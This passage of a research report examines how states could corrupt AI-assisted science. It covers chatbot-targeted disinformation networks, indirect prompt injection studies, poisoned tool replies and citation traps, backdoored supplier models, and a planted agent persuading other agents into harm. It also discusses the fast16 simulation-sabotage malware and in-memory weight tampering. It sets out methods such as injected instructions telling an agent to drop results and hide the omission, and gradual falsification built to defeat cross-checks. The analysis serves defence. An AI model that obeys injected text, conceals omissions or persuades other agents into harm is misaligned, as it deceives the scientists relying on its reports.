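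Exposing a false paper may not end its influence. Journals usually leave retracted papers online with a notice attached, and *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* notes that language models frequently cite retracted or unreliable studies. A laboratory can delete such a paper from its own retrieval corpus, but only if it knows the paper is there.

### Text networks written for chatbots

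At least one state-aligned operation, the Pravda network, seems to be publishing for AI systems on a large scale. Its websites, about 150 in total, republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train AI models, and signs that models had learned from them.

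Estimates of the network's effect vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that a later audit, which put 13 questions to four chatbots, found disinformation in only 5 per cent of answers. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) also reported much less repetition than earlier work had suggested. It found that when leading chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

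Yet two months earlier, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) had found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers. The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. GDI deliberately asked about subjects that mainstream news had hardly covered, where a search could often find only Kremlin-aligned sites.

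Language has a similar effect. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, compared with 4.0 per cent of answers in Latvian. These figures measure exposure to such sources, not whether the assistants treated their claims as true.

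All of this evidence concerns politics, and none of it shows a state publishing false chemistry for AI systems to read. The percentages cannot be applied to chemistry, because AI systems draw on different sources to answer a question about a battle and a question about an electrode. But false material may also have more influence in chemistry when few other sources cover a topic, and thin coverage probably helps poisoned training data too. The catalyst group may find only two papers on the mixture it cares about. Unless a false paper discourages it from trying, the group can test the mixture in its own laboratory, which is a better check than a voter has on a claim about the war.

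### Text and instructions hidden in ordinary web pages

An attacker may be able to manipulate an AI system's answers by adding text to an existing website. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that agents answering related questions often return to the same few forum threads and encyclopedia pages, which anyone can edit or comment on. The study simulated adding a sentence as short as 13 words to one such page. When a search returned the altered text, 38 to 51 per cent of reports mentioned what the added sentence promoted.

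Most of the questions were about topics such as restaurants, investments and antivirus software. The test closest to science used 460 questions about high-risk dietary supplements, and in 10 per cent of cases the agent recommended a compound that did not exist. An agent reviewing catalysts would presumably rely less on forums, and the attack has no effect if the agent doesn't consult the altered page.

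An attacker can also add instructions to a page, email or file, hoping that an agent will treat them as coming from its user. This is called indirect prompt injection. The catalyst group's agent might read an instruction to leave out one family of recipes and not mention the omission. The group would see a normal report. The agent's log might show what happened, but few people read a long log when the answer looks reasonable.

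*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested this combination of manipulation and concealment. The 464 participants targeted 13 models in about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenarios involved software, computer use and tasks such as shopping and handling email. All the models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

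Participants in the competition could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for, so in that respect the attack was easier than it would be in practice. But a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 139 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. A state could rehearse privately on the same commercial model and publish only the version that worked.

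Injected instructions are riskier than altered data for a state that wants to stay hidden. If somebody finds text telling an agent to conceal something, it is clear evidence of tampering, whereas a wrong measurement might be an honest mistake.

### False replies from an agent's tools

Someone who controls an agent's search tool can change what the agent finds without publishing anything. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, studied this in more than 11,000 runs, using a program that altered the tools' replies before they reached the agents. They distinguished attacks that shift an agent's beliefs from attacks that trap its course of action.

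To test beliefs, the researchers asked five agents to judge 150 claims from a general fact-checking collection. Each agent read ten search results, of which one, three or five were false. They measured the "drift rate", the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent declined to decide. The drift rate was 7.9 per cent with no false results, 40.2 per cent with one, 55.8 per cent with three and 57.9 per cent with five. As in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the first false result caused most of the increase.

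The two studies had different results on which style of text is more likely to mislead agents. Zhan and colleagues found that neutral, news-like text misled agents more often (54.8 per cent) than formal text full of citations (42.4 per cent), whereas Zhu and colleagues found papers more persuasive than news. The difference may come from comparing short passages with full documents, or from the models, most of which were older in Zhan and colleagues' test. Either way, a laboratory cannot safely tell its agents to distrust just one style.

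The trap experiment is closer to scientific work. It used a real network of 9,878 papers and their citations, to which the researchers added fake papers that cited one another in a circle. An agent reviewing the literature could follow those citations in a loop until it ran out of steps. This could happen even if the agent accepted no false claims, although some agents also listed the fake papers among the most important in the field.

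Agents entered a trap in 59.1 per cent of runs, but one model made this average look better than it should. Llama-3 had an entry rate of only 5.6 per cent because it hardly used its tools. It followed references properly in just 8 of 450 runs, and fell into the trap in 7 of those 8. The researchers then repeated both tests on five newer models, with half of the search results false in the belief test:

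| Model | Wrong verdicts | Runs that entered a trap | Share of steps spent on fake papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| Average | 42.5% | 72.7% | 35.9% |

The newer models resisted false beliefs better than the original five, which had averaged 58.4 per cent. They were no better at avoiding traps, averaging 72.7 per cent, the same as the original models without Llama-3.

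Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are separate and that resisting one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. The first claim is reasonable, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on beliefs but still entered most of the traps. The second does not fit their figures. The two newer models with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the fewest traps, and among the four original models that used their tools, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen did worst on both. There are too few models to establish a trend, but a laboratory has no reason to fear that a model that is harder to deceive will be easier to trap.

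They also found that agents wrongly rejected true claims more often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") than when it was confident (14.5 against 6.8 per cent). If this holds up, an attacker might be able to discredit a true result just by restating it in more cautious words. However, the percentages correspond to only about ten errors against five, so the finding should be tested on a larger sample.

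The traps also waste little effort. In the main experiment, agents that entered a trap spent about two steps on fake papers out of fewer than four steps in all. That is a large share of the search, but the search is so short that a state would gain almost nothing from the delay. The fake citations are more useful to an attacker, but a scientist who looks them up in an independent index will not find them.

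To use either method, an attacker has to run the tool, break into it or influence what it returns. Zhan and colleagues consider this easiest where agents choose outside tools by their descriptions, and harder where agents can reach only a few approved services. In a preliminary test, telling agents to examine tool results sceptically cut the success rate of belief attacks from 41 to 14 per cent, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed from 83 to 54 per cent.

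### Models and components from a supplier under state influence

A government with power over a model's supplier might be able to manipulate the model's answers without tampering with any paper, page or tool. How much it could do depends on how the supplier delivers the model. If the catalyst group sends its questions to a hosted service, the supplier can read them and could alter the answers for that group alone, and only on certain days. If the group downloads the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and runs them on its own computers, the supplier cannot see the questions or change the model afterwards, but it could have built in a backdoor beforehand. Chaturvedi and colleagues imagine a backdoor that makes a drug-discovery model favour a competitor's molecules.

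A downloaded model file can also attack the computer that loads it. Some model formats can contain program code as well as numbers, and Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a malicious file that runs its code when it is loaded and takes over a biomedical research cluster. The intruder could then change data and results without influencing the model's answers. Formats that hold only numbers prevent this, but they don't protect against a model whose numbers encode bad behaviour.

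One corrupt agent can mislead the others in a multi-agent system. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tested teams of agents that planned travel, wrote software and financial articles, debated questions and acted as personal assistants. One agent in a team had secret instructions to persuade the others to take a harmful action. It succeeded between 40 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to go along with it. The paper mentions a corrupted model file as one possible source of a corrupt agent, but the experiment used a written instruction. The results therefore show what a corrupt agent could do in those tasks, and do not measure how likely a supplier is to provide one.

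Political censorship is the most visible form of state influence on models. Chinese chatbots, for example, often avoid questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, which shows that a government can shape how a supplier's model treats a chosen subject. This is very weak evidence that the same model would give false answers about a scientific subject such as catalysts. Censorship is a public policy that applies to everyone, while scientific sabotage would have to stay secret and avoid misleading scientists in the supplier's own country. A supplier caught falsifying science would also lose foreign customers that its government presumably wants it to have.

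A political condition could still affect technical answers, for instance if a model did worse work for users who named a disfavoured country or institution. A laboratory can test for this by asking the same technical questions with and without the name. If the name raised the model's error rate from 20 to 30 per cent (invented figures), the laboratory would need about 290 questions in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The test would also miss any condition that the laboratory did not think to try.

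A false answer from a manipulated model would be fluent, and to a scientist it would look much like an ordinary error. Putting the same question to a model from an unrelated supplier might expose the false answer, provided the two models did not rely on the same false source. Where a research group can calculate or measure the result independently, doing so removes the supplier's influence over it.

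### The lack of security tests for science

A laboratory would need benchmarks, or standard tests, to compare how well different models resist these attacks in its own field. In March 2026 Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed the available benchmarks and found almost none for poisoning or backdoors in scientific work. They also found no established benchmark for poisoned retrieval in biomedicine, even though retrieval systems in that field draw on databases as large and changeable as PubMed, the main index of medical papers.

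There are many general security benchmarks for AI agents. AgentDojo, for example, has 629 security tests covering email, banking, travel and office work, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). But a good score on these tests is little evidence that an agent would resist manipulation in scientific work, where errors can be harder to detect. A program can easily check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account. To tell whether an agent has accepted a slightly false reaction rate, the tester has to know the true rate and how much error would change the conclusion.

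The gap has begun to close since the review. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (October 2026) includes a benchmark that pairs misleading medical evidence with clean versions of the same evidence, so testers can separate the effect of the falsehood from the difficulty of the question. Zhan and colleagues' citation traps also use real scientific papers. Chemistry and materials science would need their own tests, because a model that detects a false drug trial may be much worse at detecting false claims about how electrodes fail.

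Chaturvedi and colleagues propose having AI agents write such tests, with some acting as scientific experts and others as attackers. Their design keeps only attacks that succeed often enough against existing models. This would help find weaknesses, but the scores would exaggerate how often an average attack works. It would also give the attacks that are hardest to resist to anyone who obtained the test, including a state that wanted to know what laboratories were checking for.

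## The fast16 malware and the falsification of scientific computation

A calculation can expose an AI system's false answer only if nobody has tampered with the computer running the calculation. The clearest public case of such tampering is fast16, malware from about 2005 that changed the results of scientific simulations. Its designers also found a way to defeat the most obvious check on a simulation, which is to rerun it on a nearby computer. fast16 did not attack an AI system, but AI research agents now run simulations too.

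### A file from 2005

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, published the first analysis of the malware in *fast16* (April 2026). The researchers were looking for the oldest Windows malware that contained an engine for Lua, a small programming language that several later spying tools used. They found a file that looked like an ordinary Windows service. Somebody had uploaded it nearly ten years earlier to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. Only one program flagged it as malicious, with low confidence.

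The file referred to a driver named fast16. (A driver is a low-level program that the operating system loads to manage hardware or files.) The name had appeared in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked material from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One leaked file listed drivers that the agency's hackers might find on a computer they had broken into, with advice on what to do about them. The advice for fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on".

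The time stamps in the two main components are from July and August 2005. An author can fake a time stamp, but the driver does not run on Windows 7 or anything newer, so a much later date is unlikely.

### How it chose its programs and its moment

The driver examined programs as Windows read them from the disk. It skipped any that lacked the mark of Intel's compiler, a tool that turns source code into a working program, and checked the rest against 101 rules describing particular sequences of instructions. When a program matched, the driver changed the copy in the computer's memory. The file on the disk stayed the same, so an engineer who compared it with the manufacturer's original on a clean computer would have found no difference.

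Most of the changes only redirected the program. One block of code did arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most scientific quantities, and it had no use in theft or ordinary disruption. SentinelLABS ran the malware's rules against a large collection of software from the period to find which programs they matched. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The best candidates were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, which Chinese engineers use to design buildings, and MOHID, which models the flow of water.

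In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, another program that simulates explosions. It found that the rules fell into nine or ten groups, each written for a different build of the software, though some groups might be for other programs.

Even within a targeted program, Symantec found, fast16 acted only in full-scale simulations of blasts and detonations. The two most elaborate of its three methods required a model of high explosives, and a certain quantity in the simulation had to reach five times its starting value. The tampering then began when the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. No element is denser than about 23 at ordinary pressure. Uranium is about 19, and Symantec says it can reach 30 only under the shock compression of an implosion device. The company therefore concluded that fast16 targeted simulations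 of nuclear detonations.

Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis from April, supports that conclusion, although it did not reach it. It analyzed the malware's arithmetic and found a reference value of 19.0 and a table containing 60.0 and 48.0, but could not determine what they measured. The values make sense as densities because 19 is close to uranium's density, and 60 and 48 are among the densities at which Symantec found that the reductions reached their full size.

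The narrow conditions also made the malware harder to detect. An engineer who tested a new installation by simulating a standard car crash would have got the right answer.

### Gradual scaling

Suppose a program calculates the pressure in a material at five stages of compression, and an attacker wants to use malware to make the last value 20 per cent too low. The malware could cut every value after the first by 20 per cent, or cut them by 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent in turn. The numbers below are invented.

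| Stage | Correct pressure | Sudden reduction | Gradual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 88 | 104.5 |
| 3 | 120 | 96 | 108 |
| 4 | 130 | 104 | 110.5 |
| 5 | 140 | 112 | 112 |

Both versions end at 112. In the sudden version, the pressure drops while the material is being squeezed, which any engineer would question. In the gradual version, the pressure rises smoothly throughout, and the results could be mistaken for those of a softer material.

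Two of fast16's three methods worked gradually. They left the value unchanged below a threshold, then reduced it linearly and finally, according to Reversemode, held it at a fixed level. In the LS-DYNA version that Symantec describes, the reduction starts at a density of 30 and would bring the output down to 1 per cent of its true value at 60. At a density of 33, the output would already be about 10 per cent too low. The third method cut the output to a tenth at once.

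The false values also affected later steps of the simulation. A program of this kind uses the stress at each step to calculate how strongly the material resists further compression. If the stress is too low, the material compresses too easily, and the next step starts from a wrong density. Symantec tested this at compressions up to 33 and found that the simulated material compressed more than it should have.

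That feedback was also a weakness. Because fast16 changed single outputs but not related quantities, the results could contradict one another. Symantec thinks they might have looked reasonable to a layman but inconsistent to an expert.

### Why it spread across a facility

Engineers who distrust a result often repeat the calculation on a colleague's machine. SentinelLABS notes that a check on a separate system would have foiled the sabotage, and gives this as the reason the malware could copy itself. If every computer in the building was infected, both machines would give the same wrong answer.

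The malware had to spread thoroughly, because repeating a calculation on a clean machine would give a different result. If ten of a facility's 20 computers are infected and an engineer gets a false result on one of them, a repeat run on another machine chosen at random has a 47 per cent chance (9 in 19) of producing the same false result. If the engineer repeats the run on three other machines, the chance that all three are infected is only about 9 per cent, but it rises to 84 per cent if 19 of the 20 are infected. A saboteur who infects only half the machines therefore gains little, and may be worse off than one who infects none, because conflicting results prompt an investigation.

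fast16 copied itself from one Windows computer to another through shared folders, relying on weak or default administrator passwords. It stayed inside the local network. This kept it away from outsiders who might have discovered it, and they had no part in the engineers' cross-checks anyway.

Before installing itself, fast16 checked for 18 common security products and normally did not proceed if it found one. A computer with one of those products would probably have stayed uninfected and kept producing correct results. SentinelLABS suggests that the list reflected the products the operators expected to find in the target networks, so they presumably accepted the risk of missing some computers to avoid the larger risk of detection.

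Results could also disagree because fast16 altered them differently in different versions of the software. Symantec lists four settings for AUTODYN. Assuming a straight-line reduction, a density of 33 gives about 94 per cent of the true value under the mildest setting and 73 per cent under the harshest. Two infected computers running different builds could therefore have given different wrong answers. The malware defeated cross-checking best where everyone used the same version, which well-run computing departments tend to prefer.

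### Who made it, whom it was for and whether it worked

Nobody has publicly proved who made fast16. The leaked file shows that the NSA knew of the driver and did not want its hackers to interfere with it. That would fit either an American tool or an ally's, since the list was meant to keep operators from colliding with other states' operations as well as their own side's. SentinelLABS found version markers of a kind common on Unix systems in the 1970s and 1980s, and takes them as a sign of long-serving engineers from a government or military background. The markers are suggestive, but plenty of civilian programmers had the same habits. The strongest evidence for a state is that the work required people who understood Windows, the target programs and the physics of implosion, and who had a reason to spend years on all three.

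The case for Iran as the target is good but circumstantial. SentinelLABS cites public evidence that Iranian scientists used LS-DYNA in research relevant to nuclear weapons. In *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the security researcher Costin Raiu expresses "medium-high confidence" that fast16 was aimed at AMAD, Iran's nuclear weapons project of the early 2000s. Symantec later tied the malware to nuclear detonations, which strengthens the theory by ruling out most other users of the simulation software, though not another country with a secret weapons programme. Neither SentinelLABS nor Symantec names an infected laboratory.

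Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* also considers Iran the likely target, although the dates do not quite fit. The article describes AMAD as a pre-2004 programme, but the surviving copy of fast16 is from 2005. Related simulations may have continued after the project ended, or the 2005 copy may be a late one, which would fit Symantec's view that the malware's makers had followed the target's software updates over several years.

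It is hard to say whether fast16 worked, but Symantec found one possible sign that it did. If the malware's makers added its groups of rules in the order in which they appear, they added rules for an older version of the targeted software after covering a newer one. Perhaps the engineers using the software had noticed something odd, blamed the latest update and gone back to the previous version, and the saboteurs had then added rules for that version.

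If so, fast16 delayed the users' work but only partly deceived them, because they knew that something was wrong but looked for the cause in the wrong place. But a second team might always have used the older version, or the makers might have obtained a copy of it late, and the order of the rules might mean nothing. Symantec itself calls the evidence anecdotal.

It also leaves open what the false results would have led the users to believe. They might have trusted a design that would fail, abandoned one that would work, or lost months to numbers that made no sense. Symantec thinks that any of these would probably have delayed a weapon. That is a reasonable judgement about what the tool could do, but it doesn't show what the tool did, because nobody has heard from the victims. Weiss's account of the CIA's flawed turbines has the same gap.

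### Antiy's reading of the disclosure

The Chinese security company Antiy responded within days of the first report with *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, which praises SentinelLABS's technical work but attacks its motives. Antiy blames the United States outright for fast16. It notes that the disclosure came in April 2026, when talks over Iran were close to collapse and a renewed war seemed possible. It argues that the disclosure was meant to intimidate Iran with a show of American skill. Antiy also complains that SentinelLABS brought up Iran's compliance with the nuclear agreement but never asked whether the sabotage was lawful, and it points to SentinelOne's links with US government bodies and its government contracts.

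Antiy is right about one matter of fact, the gap between fast16 and Stuxnet. SentinelLABS says that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, but it counts from 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet. Antiy dates Stuxnet's first attack to 2008, and Symantec, an American firm, puts fast16 only about two years before Stuxnet became active.

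The argument about motive is much weaker. Timing and business links show that SentinelOne might have had a reason to please Washington, but they don't show that it acted on one. SentinelLABS also published rules for detecting fast16, which would help Iranian investigators search their old computers and would be an unlikely part of a campaign to frighten them. The disclosure could still have the effect Antiy describes, even if nobody intended it. Like the Soviet officials in Weiss's plan, a scientist who learns of the tampering may well start to doubt twenty-year-old simulations that were sound.

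Symantec's later analysis casts doubt on Antiy's account of the sabotage. Antiy describes changes "often beyond the fifth or sixth significant digit" that add up over many steps, and imagines bridges and dams failing years later. Symantec found that, at full strength, the malware reduced values to between 1 and 42 per cent of the true value. A simulated bridge also would not trigger the density-based methods, because steel and concrete are far less dense than 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

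### What carries over to shared clusters and trained models

Symantec says it does not know whether a modern version of fast16 exists. The original would be useless against most research today because it needs an obsolete version of Windows, but the idea behind it would in some ways be easier to apply today. fast16 had to reach each computer separately, whereas scientists who share a computing cluster often run a single central copy of a program. Someone who altered that copy would change everyone's results at once. If the catalyst group's agent repeated a simulation on another part of the same cluster, it would get the same wrong answer and might report that it had confirmed the result.

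Two universities whose computers are not connected will still get the same false result if both installed the same corrupted library. A laboratory that wants a real check therefore has to find out what the two calculations have in common, which is harder than confirming that they ran on different machines.

A search for the best candidate is particularly vulnerable to tampering that affects only scores above a threshold. Suppose a simulation should give three catalysts scores of 80, 90 and 100, but an altered program reduces high scores progressively, to 78, 76 and 74. The ranking is now reversed, so the group makes the worst of the three in the laboratory. A test on familiar materials would not reveal the tampering, because ordinary catalysts fall below the threshold and still get correct scores.

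The damage could also outlast the malware if the false results are used to train AI models. Scientists often train models on simulation results, because a trained model can estimate in a moment what a simulation takes hours to calculate. If 200 of 10,000 training simulations fall in the range that the malware alters and come out 10 per cent too low, the average error across the whole set is only 0.2 per cent. Testing the model on further simulations from the same cluster would not reveal even that error, because the test results would contain it too. The training set would also have no correct results in the altered range to offset the false ones.

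Other features of fast16 would be hard for a modern attacker to reproduce. Its makers had to know which programs and versions the target used, and roughly what the engineers were trying to simulate. They also had to write new rules as the software changed. Scientific code now changes faster, partly because AI systems such as Claude rewrite it, and each revision could break an alteration designed for the previous version. But a state could use the same AI systems to keep up with these changes.

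It is less clear whether research agents would notice the inconsistencies that an expert might have noticed in 2005. An agent would miss them if it read only the final score from each of a thousand simulations, but if told to check every run for physical consistency, it might do better than an engineer who checks only a few.

### Hardware tampering that changes a model's answers

Attackers can also target the computer that runs an AI model, which has to load the model's weights into memory to run it. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that they could electrically disturb a graphics chip's memory and cause errors in areas they had not accessed. According to the university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, they worked on a type of Nvidia chip common in high-performance computing and changed a single bit in the exponent of a model's weight.

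The exponent sets the size of a number, so flipping one of its bits can change the number enormously. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. A weight that large is more likely to wreck a model than to mislead anyone, so such a flip is closer to disruption than to the careful scaling in fast16.

A 29 October 2026 report from the security company Eclypsium is closer to fast16. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) notes that Eclypsium worked with Nvidia to demonstrate that compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report's central point that a component with enough privileges can alter a model in memory after the normal checks have finished. The report calls the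 difference between the model that passed the checks and the one producing answers an "integrity gap". fast16 exploited the same gap when it changed programs in memory and left the files on the disk unchanged.

何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. It warns that states, including China, Russia and the United States, could use these methods against specific users.

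The attacker first needs deep access. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host machine that runs the model, including its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. An intruder who controls that machine may be able to change a laboratory's data directly, which would often be simpler than altering the model. Altering the model makes more sense when the machine belongs to a company whose service many laboratories use, or when the intruder wants to influence answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

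According to 何, Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protection blocks them. 何 also reports that two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings. Eclypsium sells protection for such infrastructure and Nvidia sells the hardware, so neither is a neutral judge of how serious the problem is. The demonstrations show that tampering in memory can change a model's answer. They are much weaker evidence that a state could bias a model's answers on one scientific subject for months while its other outputs stayed normal, as a saboteur would need to do to stay hidden.

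Detecting such a bias would be harder than detecting fast16. Two clean computers running the same simulation should produce nearly the same numbers, so a single comparison with a clean machine can expose a 10 per cent error. A language model may answer the same question differently each time even when nobody has tampered with it, so a laboratory would have to compare hundreds of answers to detect a modest bias, as in the test for political conditions. It would first need a copy of the model on a machine the intruder had not reached.

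## Corrupting experiments in automated laboratories

A real experiment can expose a falsified simulation or show that an altered protein design does not work. But in a self-driving laboratory, software also measures out the chemicals, reads the instruments and stores the results, so an intruder who controls it can falsify the experiment too. There may be nobody in the room to notice. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes laboratories that run overnight and have data ready by morning, including a system from the company Ginkgo that can operate more than 100 pieces of equipment.

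### Where false data can enter the loop

A self-driving laboratory repeats four steps. A model proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and software updates the model.

In the catalyst group's laboratory, an intruder could edit the protocol (the program that sets out each step) so that every recipe gets too little nickel. The intruder could instead change the command on its way to the pump, the reading on its way back from the potentiostat, or the result after the software has stored it.

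The right check depends on where the tampering happened. A changed protocol or command produces a different catalyst, which the instrument measures accurately. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the change, so someone has to analyse what is on the electrode. If the intruder changed the reading, the catalyst itself is as intended, and a second instrument would give the right value. If the intruder edited only the stored result and the instrument keeps its own copy, that copy would still be correct.

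Some measurements depend on software even before they are stored. EcoBOT, a plant-growing system at Berkeley Lab, uses image analysis to pick out roots from the noisy background of the fluid they grow in. An intruder who changed that program could falsify the root measurements without altering the photographs.

### How one false reading misleads the search

A common way to choose experiments is to keep two numbers for each recipe: μ, the current estimate of its performance, and σ, the uncertainty in that estimate. The optimiser picks the recipe with the highest value of

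μ + kσ

where k sets how much weight uncertainty gets. A high k sends the optimiser to recipes it knows little about, and a low k keeps it near the best ones found so far. Han and Scarlett (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, study attacks on this rule, which is known as GP-UCB.

In this example, three recipes, A, B and C, have true scores of 60, 72 and 66. The optimiser starts with an estimate of about 60 for each, with an uncertainty of 10, and each measurement also has an uncertainty of 10. After n readings of a recipe, μ is the average of those readings and one extra value of 60, and σ is 10/√(n + 1). For simplicity, every reading equals the true score except the first reading of recipe B, which an intruder lowers from 72 to 52. The table shows the values after one reading of each recipe, with k set to 1.

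| Recipe | True score | μ + σ, honest readings | μ + σ, one false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 + 7.1 = 67.1 | 60 + 7.1 = 67.1 |
| B | 72 | 66 + 7.1 = 73.1 | 56 + 7.1 = 63.1 |
| C | 66 | 63 + 7.1 = 70.1 | 63 + 7.1 = 70.1 |

If all the readings are genuine, the optimiser chooses B and stays with it, but the false reading makes it choose C instead. Further readings of C reduce C's uncertainty, but C's total never falls below 66, so the optimiser never goes back to B. The group ends up with a catalyst that scores 66 instead of one that scores 72, even though all but one of its readings were genuine.

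With a larger k, the search can recover from a false reading. If k is 2, the optimiser runs 21 more experiments on A and C and then tries B again. A genuine reading would then put B back in the lead, so the intruder would have to falsify that reading too. Without the first false reading, the optimiser would have run 20 of those 21 experiments on B. At the hydrogen-catalyst platform's average of two and a half hours per recipe, the single false reading would waste about 50 hours.

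Real optimisers also use each reading to revise their estimates for similar recipes. In this example, the false reading lowers the estimate for B by 10 points. It would also lower the estimate for an untested recipe by 8 points if that recipe's performance had a correlation of 0.8 with B's. A true reading of that recipe would help to correct the estimate for B in the same way, but the optimiser is now less likely to test it.

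Han and Scarlett prove that an attacker can steer nearly all of a long search into a chosen region with a limited amount of tampering. The attacker lowers readings outside the region and leaves those inside it alone, so the tampering can stop once the optimiser has settled there. The total tampering is at most the largest change to any one reading multiplied by the number of clearly poor experiments that the search would run without interference. An efficient optimiser runs few poor experiments, so misleading it takes less tampering. Remeasuring the winning recipe by hand would not expose the attack, because that recipe's readings are genuine.

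Their proof assumes that the attacker can see which experiment comes next. *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) analyses an optimiser that allows for some false readings. The optimiser picks each experiment at random from weighted options, which makes its next choice harder to predict.

### AEGIS and runs that fail silently

An accident can mislead the search in the same way. In *AEGIS* (July 2026), Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues point out that a failed run often produces no error message, only bad data that later experiments build on. They worked with the Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot that moves liquids between containers and is common in university laboratories. It cannot sense whether it has drawn up or delivered any liquid. Robots whose pressure sensors can detect this cost $100,000 to $300,000.

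AEGIS first has a language model read the protocol and compare it with 22 rules, such as using a fresh pipette tip between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. The researchers tested this on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained an error they had planted. All five models tested caught all 13. With the rules, the models wrongly flagged one to three correct protocols. Without the rules, most models wrongly flagged six to eight. Two supposedly correct protocols from the manufacturer's tutorials turned out to contain a real error.

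Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the perfect score applies only to anticipated mistakes. An intruder could make a change that no rule covers, such as replacing one reasonable concentration with another.

The second part of AEGIS monitors the pipette through an ordinary webcam. It caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells (the small compartments of a test plate). At that rate, a 96-well plate with one failed well would produce about 57 false alarms, so a second AI model checks the suspicious images before the robot stops. In live tests with coloured dye, the combined system caught an incomplete delivery in three of five runs for each colour, and in all five when every well was sent to the second model. With water, which is almost invisible in a clear tip, it caught none of five, and one of five when every well was sent.

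Small errors were the hardest to detect. The camera system caught all three cases in which the robot delivered only a quarter of the liquid, but only one of three in which it delivered three-quarters. Three cases of each is a tiny sample, but the pattern makes sense and would favour a saboteur, who would probably prefer a small error. The system also relies on the shape of the tip and the liquid in it, so it would not detect the right amount of the wrong chemical. It uses the first six wells of every run as its baseline, so tampering that began with the first well could become part of that baseline.

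Setty and colleagues designed AEGIS for accidents. These are fairly common, so tampering could easily be mistaken for one. The University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium describes robots' handling of objects in today's self-driving laboratories as brittle and says the robots have trouble seeing transparent and fragile labware.

### Safe-SDL and the auditable laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (February 2026) also deals mostly with accidents. The framework's software simulates each operation before the robots carry it out and rejects any that would leave a defined safe region. In the main example, an AI planner wants to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300°C, so the software rejects the plan, and the planner proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes instead.

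This protects people and equipment, but it does much less to keep the results accurate. A pump that delivers 5 per cent too little nickel skews the results while the experiment stays within the safe region. The software also depends on its sensors. If a thermometer reads 30 degrees too low, the reactor can run 30 degrees over its limit while the software treats it as safe. A mechanical pressure-relief valve, which the framework also recommends, would still work.

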